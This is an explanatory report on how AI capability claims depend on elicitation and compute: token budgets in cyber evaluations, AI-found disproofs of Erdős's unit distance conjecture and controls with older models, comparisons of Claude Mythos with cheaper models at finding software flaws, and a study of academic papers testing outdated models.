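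### Whether anyone can afford the larger budget

With a budget of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive one. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A government institute can afford that more easily than a small research group testing many models. Costs rise quickly with larger budgets, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that some tests of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool that ends testing when further runs would add little information.

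In the cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. The budget rose 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, so gaining as many points again would take another 20-fold increase, to 1 billion tokens. One recent model has already used as many as 1 billion tokens in MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch.

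A user may care more about the average number of tokens used per success, counting the tokens used in failed attempts. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every run used its full budget, each success would take 40 million tokens with the small budget and about 167 million with the large one. An attacker who can choose among many targets might therefore prefer many short runs, while someone who needs one particular hard task done may have to use long ones.

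The cost also has to be compared with that of human work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord objects that people extrapolate the time-horizon trend without knowing what the work costs. If the cost of agents rises faster than the length of the tasks they can do, agents could eventually become too expensive to use for those tasks.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a model can cost more to run without being worse value. If a ten-hour task takes ten times as many tokens as a one-hour task, the model still costs the same fraction of a person's wages. The model gets closer to being uneconomical only if that fraction rises. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not require such a rise, but the data it uses to illustrate the argument are invented.

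AISI's comparison of tokens with human time gives this view some support. With an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, the tokens needed per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer. But the comparison used only the successful run that took the fewest tokens on each task. A customer also has to pay for failed runs, which can use a great many tokens when the budget is large.

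## The unit distance problem, solved by a new model and then by a public one

A new model's solution to an unsolved math problem, like a higher benchmark score, doesn't necessarily show that AI has gained a new ability, though people tend to conclude that it does. An older model might have solved the problem too, if someone had prompted it well or let it try often enough. This possibility came up in May 2026 over the unit distance problem, a famous problem in geometry.

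### An 80-year-old question about distances

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With five points, the maximum is seven pairs. For large n, the exact answer is too complicated to find, so mathematicians study how fast the maximum grows.

A row of points one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains how Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point three steps across and four steps up is exactly one unit away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point far from the edges then has 12 partners instead of 4, which gives about 6n pairs in a large grid. With the best spacing for each n, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n:

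n^(1 + C/log log n), for some constant C

The fraction C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured, and most experts believed, that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the maximum would stay below n^(1+ε) for all large enough n.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) pairs at unit distance, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper limit grows as n^(4/3), so the true growth rate remains unknown.

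The model's construction generalizes Erdős's grid by building grids in many dimensions from richer number systems and projecting them onto the plane. It produces more unit-distance pairs than Erdős's grid only when the number of points is enormous. A small example of a similar kind has 5,916 unit-distance pairs among 1,345 points, fewer than the 7,632 in a square grid of 1,296 points.

OpenAI described the model as general-purpose. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems, and had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies. Nine outside mathematicians published a simplified proof with their comments. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, states that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used Codex to help improve the write-up.

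### The same result from older models

Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5 Pro to disprove the conjecture too. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, reported the result. GPT-5.5 Pro was already on sale to the public. A safety report updated on 24 April (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, with extra test-time compute used in parallel. The model was therefore finished before OpenAI published the disproof and could not have learned that proof in training.

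The writer Erik Hoel read the whole transcript and described it in The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*. By Hoel's account, the model received only this help:

- a statement that a disproof was already known
- a request to generate a few profound ideas
- a request to expand on one of those ideas

Hoel does not say how many other conversations failed, or whether the model could search the web, where the proof was already available.

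In a similar experiment, Google researchers gave the problem to Gemini 3.1 Pro with internet access switched off (Lin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2026, *Stellar Colosseum*). This model also predates the disproof, since it appears in the comparison table of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. It ran in an elaborate scaffold that generates many candidate strategies, looks for flaws in each, and merges the strategies along with the objections to them. After 15 rounds of exploration, the system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof.

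Lin and colleagues call this an independent rediscovery of the approach, but they do not report that anyone has checked the draft as a complete proof or say whether the prompt revealed that the conjecture was false. The scaffold itself also improves results considerably. On TCS-Bench, a set of 300 theorems from theoretical computer science research, Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% when asked directly and 54.0% in the scaffold.

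### Hoel's demand for controls and Brown's reply

Hoel argues that a discovery shows a new capability only if someone has tested earlier models and seen them fail. Without such controls, the discovery could also be explained by OpenAI trying many open problems until the model solved one, by this problem being unusually easy, or by better elicitation. Hoel writes that if GPT-5.5 Pro only needed to be told that a disproof existed, then all we know for sure is that the new model doesn't need that hint. Some older model surely could not have solved the problem with any amount of help, but nobody knows which one. Hoel raises the same objection about the software flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos found.

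He also asks whether OpenAI rewrote the prompt many times or quietly specialized the model. In reply to similar doubts, a commenter on Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) said that OpenAI's paper includes the exact prompt, an instruction to prove or disprove the conjecture. The commenter added that the paper describes the solution as completely automated. Another commenter found this hard to believe because such experiments usually take a lot of trial and error, but offered no evidence about this one.

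Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model makes such discoveries easier, according to The Intrinsic Perspective. This fits his argument in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that single scores don't show how much performance depends on test-time compute. He proposes comparing curves of performance against compute instead.

Hoel and Brown could both be right, because Hoel is asking whether older models can make the discovery at all, and Brown is talking about how much effort it takes. Ma's result shows that the new model was not the only one capable of finding the proof. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 Pro is just as good, because the two models got different prompts. Brown's claim also needs a control. To show that the discovery is "easier" for the new model, someone has to measure how often an older model succeeds.

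### How much the hint helped

Gowers proposes a way to measure hints in his comments for Alon and colleagues. The difficulty of a proof, he suggests, depends on the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert without a hint of k bits could try all 2ᵏ possibilities instead, so a rough measure is:

difficulty = 2ᵏ + t

Here t is the time the expert needs to finish the proof once they have the hints. Gowers's first hint for the unit distance problem is "Look for a counterexample". Gowers thinks this hint is worth more than one bit, even though the only alternative is to look for a proof, because almost everyone expected the conjecture to be true. He had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture.

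Information theory can be used to quantify this. Learning that a claim is true gives you log₂(1/p) bits of information, where p is the probability you had given it. Someone who thought the conjecture had a 5% chance of being false would get log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, from learning that it is false.

The hint probably helped a model less than it would have helped a mathematician who shared the common belief. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, noticed that the internal model had spent most of its recorded reasoning looking for a counterexample, without being told to.

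Looking for a counterexample was also not enough for Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal that summer. He had briefly tried to build one from number systems of limited complexity and got nowhere. Sawin explains why it was easy to get stuck there. With any fixed number system, the natural generalization of Erdős's grid gives the same growth as the grid itself, so nothing suggests that changing the system would help. The improvement comes from letting the number systems become more complex as the number of points grows, a step that GPT-5.5 Pro still had to find.

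Melanie Matchett Wood gives the hint more weight. She thinks if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to find a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. If she is right, knowing that a disproof exists helps mainly by showing that a search is worth the time.

Ma may also have helped GPT-5.5 Pro by choosing which idea to expand. If the model offered four ideas and Ma picked the promising one, his choice supplied two bits of information. Hoel points out that a script could tell the model to pursue every idea to the end, which would take about four times as much computation in this example. So Ma's help was real, but an automated search could have replaced part of it, and the model still had to supply most of the mathematics.

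### Success rates and repeated attempts

After checking the original proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. With the largest token budget, the internal model succeeded about half the time, according to Understanding AI, so the original success was not a fluke, at least at that budget. At that rate, five independent attempts would produce at least one proof about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵). Measuring GPT-5.5 Pro's success rate with the same prompt and budgets would show how much easier the internal model made the discovery.

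A large increase in the success rate can look like a new ability. Suppose an older model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts and a newer one in 5%, and each model gets 100 independent attempts.

| | Success per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.1% | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| Newer model | 5% | 99.4% | 20 |

A laboratory that gives each model 100 attempts will probably see the older model fail every time and the newer one succeed. It may then conclude that the task has just become possible, when success has only become more likely. The older model could already do the task with about 50 times as many attempts.

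That change can still matter a great deal. If an attempt costs $300, the average cost of a success falls from $300,000 to $6,000. Someone also has to pick out the correct proof, and the older model in this example would produce about 999 failures for each one, many of which might look convincing. Wood warns that OpenAI's result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Unless a computer can check the proofs, the work of rejecting wrong ones could make the older model useless for this purpose.

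The same arithmetic limits what Hoel's controls can show. If an older model fails ten times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate would fail all ten times about 5% of the time. This upper bound falls to 3% after 100 straight failures and to 0.1% after about 3,000.

### Why AI companies were working on Erdős problems

A model can also get many chances by working through a long list of problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* traces the interest in Erdős to a website the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023. Erdős had scattered his problems across more than a thousand papers, and Bloom began collecting them for his own use. By the time of the article, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, and AI companies had realized it could serve as a benchmark.

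Hobbyists produced most of the early results. In December 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, began giving batches of the problems to GPT-5.2. It made little progress when they told it that a problem was open, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Their first apparent success repeated a result that Erdős had published in 1977. By 4 January 2026, they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve another problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. Price had a new chat check the previous chat's proof, and repeated this until he had a workable solution.

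Their experience suggests another reason Ma's hint may have worked. Telling a model that someone has already solved the problem may stop it from giving up. If so, a prompt that revealed nothing about the answer might have had some of the same benefit.

In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind searched more systematically, using Gemini to go through 700 conjectures that the site listed as open. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, or about 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. If each of the 353 problems cost $300 to attempt, each solution cost about $11,800.

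A model with a low success rate is still likely to make discoveries if it attempts enough problems. A model with an independent 1% chance of solving each of 353 problems would solve at least one of them about 97% of the time. Someone who heard only about the success would greatly overestimate the model's chance on the next problem. DeepMind's figures include the failures, so readers can avoid that mistake. OpenAI's announcement mentions a collection of problems but not how many it contained or how many the model solved.

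This kind of selection does not make the unit distance result trivial. Bloom had put the problem on a list of his top ten Erdős problems a month before the announcement, and Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. But most had probably been trying to prove the conjecture. In his comments for Alon and colleagues, Bloom says that finding the disproof took someone who was willing to spend serious time trying to refute Erdős, believed in generalizing the old construction, and knew the right part of number theory. Few people met all these conditions, but a model can easily try unpromising approaches and draw on a wide range of mathematics.

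### A prompt that told the model not to give up

In July 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. This time it used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it was releasing to the public, and it published the prompt.

The conjecture is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. If no single line is the only connection between two parts of a graph, then according to the conjecture, one can choose a set of loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. For the edges of a cube, the outlines of the six faces form such a set, because each edge borders two faces.

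According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, the prompt told the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents and to spend at least eight hours on the problem before considering giving up. Sixty-four agents working for eight hours would total 512 agent-hours. The prompt also told the model not to dismiss the problem as unsolved. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the effort.

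None of those instructions contains any information about the proof. A user who entered only the conjecture might have received a short reply saying that the problem was open and wrongly concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve it. Barreto and Price had run into much the same difficulty with GPT-5.2.

OpenAI published the prompt, so other researchers can run the control that Hoel wants by giving an older model the same instructions, number of agents and working time. An older model might well succeed, because the proof is short and needed few new ideas. Sutherland also expects language models to find easy solutions to more problems reputed to be hard. If GPT-5.5 Pro proved the conjecture under the same conditions, the July result would be better evidence for the value of the prompt than for progress between the two models.

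### Controls for later proofs

Similar tests would help in judging the larger proofs of October and November 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Telling an older model that a proof exists would give away less in that case, because most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, but it could still encourage the model to keep working. Testers would need a model trained before the proof appeared and would have to switch off its internet access, as Lin and colleagues did.

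They would also have to match any human guidance. A mathematician who suggests an approach or rejects a bad idea is giving the model hints in Gowers's sense, so a fair test would give the older model equivalent help. Reports of discoveries do not always include enough detail to make that possible. Lin and colleagues surveyed AI-assisted results in mathematics up to September 2026 and found that differences in human involvement, disclosure and evaluation made it hard to tell what each part of the process had contributed.

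## Software flaws found by Claude Mythos and looked for again with smaller models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model only to selected partners, so they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. Other researchers soon tested whether cheaper models could find the same flaws. Their tests partly provide the controls Hoel asks for, but many gave the cheaper models help that Mythos did not have, or far fewer chances than Mythos had.

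### What Anthropic claimed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. The best-known were a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, two open-source operating systems.

The researchers also compared Mythos with Anthropic's earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (attacks that make use of a flaw) only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. In another test, each model ran once from each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs, and the researchers graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the lowest level 150 to 175 times, the next level about 100 times and the third level once. Mythos caused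 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took full control of ten programs, the highest level. This second test is close to a matched comparison, although one model's run may use much more computing than another's.

The search for unknown flaws used a simple scaffold. Claude ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws, separate copies of Mythos each examined one file, and a final copy checked the reports. On OpenBSD, about 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A thousand runs of Opus 4.6 in the same scaffold would have shown how much of the result depended on the new model.

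### Eight models shown the right passage

The best-known reply came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, describes giving eight small or cheap models the function (a short, self-contained piece of code) that contained the FreeBSD flaw. He explained where the function's input came from and asked the models to assess the code's security. All eight found the flaw, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

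The OpenBSD flaw requires harder reasoning. GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, Kimi K2 explained part of it, and a third model declared the code robust. Fort acknowledges that the prompts often contained hints and that the models would do no better in a fully independent search.

After a reader questioned the FreeBSD result, Fort ran seven of the models on both the original function and the repaired one, usually three times each. The models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the original code, but reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The first test could not have revealed these false positives, because a program that called all code unsafe would also have scored eight out of eight.

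False alarms matter much more in a large search, where most code is sound. If a share p of passages contain a flaw, and a model flags a fraction s of those and a fraction f of the sound ones, then:

share of alarms that are real = s × p / [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 passages contain a flaw and the model flags all 10. At the false-alarm rate of about 68% from Fort's test, those 10 would be among about 6,800 alarms. At a rate of 1%, there would be about 110 alarms to check. The repaired function in Fort's test still closely resembles the flawed one, so the rate on ordinary code is probably below 68%, but the test doesn't show by how much.

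### Why searching is a different task

A model searching a whole codebase has to decide where to look, what kind of mistake to look for, which suspicions to pursue and when to stop. A tester who gives it the right function has already made the first decision, and a hint may settle the second. The core of FreeBSD has roughly 35,000 files. If all were equally likely to contain the flaw, pointing to the right one would give the model about 15 bits of information (log₂ 35,000). Supplying that information is part of the search, so it should count as elicitation effort.

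*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, measured how much this narrowing helps by giving five publicly available models either the whole file or only the function, with eight runs each. For the FreeBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 never named the right function as its main finding when given the whole file, and GPT-5.4 did so in two runs. Given only the function, both models identified the flaw in all eight runs, though neither gave the full explanation that the marking scheme required.

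Semgrep used a plain prompt, and a better scaffold may find more with the same model. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs. Vidoc Security, another security company, ran the same model in a workflow that reviews code in pieces. Opus 4.6 reproduced the flaw in all three of those runs, while GPT-5.4 failed in all three of its own, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. The two companies may have marked the answers differently, but the contrast suggests that Opus 4.6 could do more than Semgrep's runs showed.

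Fort also asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, which is a separate task from finding it. Several gave plausible plans, but he did not have them build or test anything. Mythos had produced a working exploit without human help. Fort accepts that Mythos may be well ahead at exploiting flaws, but argues that defenders mainly need to find and repair them.

### AISLE's reply that the scaffold can do the narrowing

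Fort answers the criticism about hints by arguing that real systems also narrow the search before a model looks closely, as Anthropic's does when it ranks files. His *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that tests this by going through every file, so that he doesn't choose the passages himself. For each file, a cheap model writes a security briefing, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times.

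Six models given the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw found it in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-5.4 found it in all three of its runs, compared with two of eight using Semgrep's plain prompt. When given the repaired file, the models still reported the flaw in one of 18 runs. But the test counted only reports of that flaw, so a model could raise any number of other alarms without penalty. In an independent rerun by clearbluejar on about 50 files, two open models found the flaw but also raised 30 false alarms, which an extra checking stage reduced to five.

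Fort then scanned the whole core of FreeBSD with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic checks, and his team examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked. Several described real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. The computing for this scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the model comparisons cost less than $100, excluding the human review.

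This is good evidence that cheap models can find real flaws without being told where to look, but weaker evidence that they can find the same flaws as Mythos. Fort's published results do not include a rediscovery of the OpenBSD flaw. When he tested other models on the file with the 26-year-old bug, each found it in at least two runs out of three, but he knew about that bug only because a small model had already found it. Flaws chosen this way will tend to be easy for small models to find.

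AISLE's later evidence comes from its full commercial system. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three publicly credited FreeBSD flaws for AISLE and three for Anthropic. In an April 2026 security release of OpenSSL, widely used encryption software, AISLE received credit for five flaws and Anthropic for one, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. Mythos had found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. By late August, AISLE had found six of the ten curl flaws then awaiting publication.

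The projects' maintainers confirmed these findings, so readers don't have to take AISLE's word for them. They show that a well-built system using widely available models can find flaws that earlier searches, including one by Mythos, missed. We can't use them to compare the underlying models, because nobody matched the time, computing or human work behind the two companies' searches. AISLE had been scanning such projects since mid-2025, and Fort says nobody outside Anthropic can know whether Anthropic searched all of OpenSSL.

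Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits if people credit the model. AISLE benefits if they credit the system around the model, because it sells such a system, which can run on other companies' models.

### Six flaws in one fixed scaffold

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested three other models more systematically. They chose six Mythos-linked flaws whose public fixes showed what had been wrong. Each model made three attempts at each flaw, with the same prompt, tools and limits. It received the right file but no description of the flaw, and a second stage checked its reports. The researchers then compared the reports with the fixes by hand.

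| Model | Successful attempts | Reports submitted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 18 | 16 | $60.87 |
| "Claude Opus 4.7" | 1 of 18 | 16 | $88.08 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 18 | 21 | $3.50 |

GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and another flaw in two. No model found the OpenBSD flaw. The models usually reported another plausible problem in the same file. The "Opus 4.7" row may describe a different model, because the paper gives its technical name as claude-opus-4-20250514, which is the older Claude Opus 4.

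David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence does not yet distinguish the effect of Mythos's ability from that of the scaffold and search budget Anthropic used. Their own test can't do this either, because they did not run Mythos. Their budget was also small, with GPT-5.5's attempts costing about $3.40 each, compared with nearly $20 for an average Mythos run on OpenBSD. Three failures in a row are only weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw.

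They also note that a benchmark like theirs needs files without flaws, to measure how often a model reports flaws that aren't there. Mythos had already found all six flaws in the test, and a test built from one model's successes favors that model because it leaves out flaws that the model missed and others might find.

### Independent tests that put Mythos ahead

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports ten runs each by Mythos and Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. Mythos also finished the whole attack three times, which no earlier model had done. Because both models had the same token limit, these results are good evidence of a difference between them, although AISI's budget curves show that the size of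 such a gap can depend on the limit.

Mythos also leads on benchmarks of exploit building. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites ExploitBench scores of 57.2 for Mythos, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, and put Mythos around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months.

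The evidence is mixed on whether Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The security company XBOW had early access, and Ziegler (2026, *Mythos for Offensive Security*) called Mythos substantially better than earlier models at finding possible flaws, especially from source code. But SecurityWeek reports that when XBOW tested models on website flaws with a fixed token budget, Mythos did better than Opus 4.6 and worse than GPT-5.5.

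Mosk also found that firms with access to Mythos more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access. But the firms with access also received usage credits, and Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the program. Epoch AI therefore considers it unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and thinks the model's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious.

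### The control that would separate model from effort

A fair test would give every model the same code, hints and budget. It would include sound and repaired code as well as flawed code, and choose the flaws without regard to which model had found them. It would also penalize false alarms. If a real flaw earns 10 points and each false alarm loses 1, a model that reports 20 real flaws and 150 false ones scores 50, while one that reports 12 real flaws and 10 false ones scores 110.

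In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) came closest to this for models other than Mythos. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent program through the same scanning process on a real codebase whose flaws were not yet public. For four of the models, they also compared a minimal prompt with a carefully written one that listed types of flaw and explained how to avoid false alarms. The table gives averages of two runs, with the minimal prompt's result before each arrow.

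| Model | Confirmed flaws | False reports | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 → 86.5 | 10.0% → 6.5% | $99.70 → $108.20 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 → 91.5 | 18.4% → 11.2% | $6.40 → $19.90 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 → 71.5 | 13.3% → 28.4% | $13.30 → $70.80 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.0 → 21.0 | 32.3% → 20.8% | $0.12 → $0.22 |

The better prompt cut GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.1 from 49.5 flaws to 15 and put the much cheaper Composer-2.5 slightly ahead of GPT-5.5. This supports AISLE's view that a good system can make up for a weaker model. But the smallest model, Gemma, remained far behind, and GLM-5.1's gain came with five times the cost and twice the rate of false reports. Even this study does not compare the models at equal spending.

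The next table shows how far the main tests meet the requirements.

| Test | Equal treatment of models | What the model searched | False alarms counted | Mythos included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, crash test | One run per starting point | About 7,000 starting points | Only actual crashes counted | Yes |
| Fort, eight models | Same passage | One function | Added later | No |
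| David and Gervais | Same scaffold and limits | One or two files | No | No |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Same token limit as Opus 4.6 | A simulated network | Not applicable | Yes |
| Galea Curmi and Wilde | Same process, unequal spending | About 150 files | Yes | No |

The next step would be to add Mythos to a study like the one by Galea Curmi and Wilde, but outsiders have had trouble testing it in their own scaffolds. For *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), Semgrep could run it only inside Anthropic's security product. Mythos found 20 of 144 known flaws of one type and ranked 15th of 17 set-ups. However, the product was looking for many other types of flaw at the same time, and Semgrep marked its answers by a different method. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws in the best of three scaffolds as in the worst, so Mythos's low ranking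 may have more to do with Anthropic's product than with the model.

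## Academic studies that test weaker models and speak of AI in general

Researchers in medicine, law and education often ask whether AI can do a task, and usually answer by testing one or two models. A team might give written patient cases to GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, with a plain prompt and no tools. If the model does badly, the team may write in the abstract that large language models fail at diagnosis. A doctor who reads only the abstract could reasonably think this applies to the best AI available.

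*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how often academic studies test weaker models and speak of AI in general. It uses the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between what AI can currently do and what published studies report. Those studies often report what older, cheaper and less well elicited models could do.

### From 112,303 records to 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for work from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models or well-known examples such as ChatGPT and Claude, and found 112,303 records. An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, screened the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that had tested at least one named, released model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The researchers could get the full text of 4,766 of these. A separate sample suggested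 that the search had found about 60% of the relevant papers in two of the catalogue's topic areas, and that the missed papers had not tested better models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, was used to measure how far behind the tested models were. A single benchmark can't compare models over many years because the newest models eventually all score near the top. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI borrowed this method from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams. GPT-5 is set at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and only differences between scores are meaningful.

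For each paper, the gap is:

ECI gap = ECI of the best public model on the test date − ECI of the best model the paper tested

Most papers do not give a test date. For those, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 papers.

### A median gap of 10.45 points

The median paper was 10.45 points behind the best public model. A quarter of the papers were within about 1 point of it, and another quarter were more than 16 points behind. The median gap was about 1.3 times the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI similarly notes that roughly 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. The best public score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals about ten months of progress.

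The gap grew by an estimated 4.07 points a year, as researchers moved to better models only about two-thirds as fast as the best models improved. The growth was uneven, with a median gap of 12.63 points for papers published in 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 from 2025 on. The 2023 figure equals the gap between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. By 2024, GPT-4 was the most commonly tested model, and it was probably still close to the best.

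An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general rather than only the models tested. This estimate corrects an AI reader's labels using 231 papers that two people also labelled. Using only one person's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the person. The odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% with each publication year. The estimate counts a general conclusion the same way whether the paper tested ten leading models or a single weak one.

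### Older models, cheaper versions and unreported settings

Gringras and Salahshoor divide the publication elicitation gap into three parts. The first is time, because newer models come out before or soon after a study begins. The second is that researchers choose a cheaper or weaker model when the same company already offers a better one. A leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a smaller model from the same company, so researchers with little money have good reason to choose the smaller one.

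The effect of testing a cheaper version is hard to measure. Among 4,014 papers for which a stronger version from the same family had come out within 90 days of the tested one, the median difference was 12.63 points. But the researchers had selected these papers because a stronger version existed, so the difference had to be positive. In most of them, the tested version was GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger one was GPT-4, with recorded release dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which puts these pairs outside the limit and lowers the median to 8.54.

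Most studies also don't fully report the settings they used. Of 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% reported whether it was on. Only 5.6% of full texts on models that could use tools reported whether the model had access to any, and about 1% reported every setting that applied.

The 10.45 points do not include any loss from poor settings. The ECI uses the best score each model has achieved on each benchmark, so a study that used poor settings would be further behind than its gap suggests. But an unreported setting is not necessarily a bad one, since a team may have switched reasoning on and forgotten to mention it.

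### How small losses compound

Several slightly poor test settings can together lower a model's score substantially. Suppose a test falls short in nine ways, and each reduces the score to 95% of what it would otherwise have been. If the effects are independent, the model scores about 63% of its best (0.95⁹). If each reduces the score to 90%, the model scores about 39% of its best (0.90⁹).

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified. They start from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and apply nine downgrades, ending at 9.9%, or about 12% of the original. Nobody ran the final configuration, so the 12% is not a measurement. Only three of the nine factors come from scores on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a switch to an older model. They estimated the other six from the nearest published tests, one of which compared models from different companies.

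The nine factors are also unlikely to be independent. A planning scaffold and a reasoning mode may do much the same job, so removing either might lower performance by 5% while removing both lowers it by 40%. Multiplying the separate losses would predict a total loss of only about 10%. Multiplying can also overstate the loss. If a model can't use its tools without a scaffold, removing the tools along with the scaffold lowers performance no further. The true total could therefore be higher or lower than 12%.

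Gringras and Salahshoor counted the papers that had three problems at once: a gap of at least 12 points, an elicitation problem such as an unreported reasoning mode, and a general conclusion with no human comparison. About 9% of the papers they could assess had all three. The share rises to 37% if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison counts as the third problem.

### How much the result depends on estimated dates

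Only 18.4% of the full texts gave a test date. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the main figure. The next table shows how the median changes under other assumptions.

| Papers and assumption | Number of papers | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| All, tested 180 days before publication (main result) | 12,668 | 10.45 |
| All, tested at publication | 12,671 | 14.84 |
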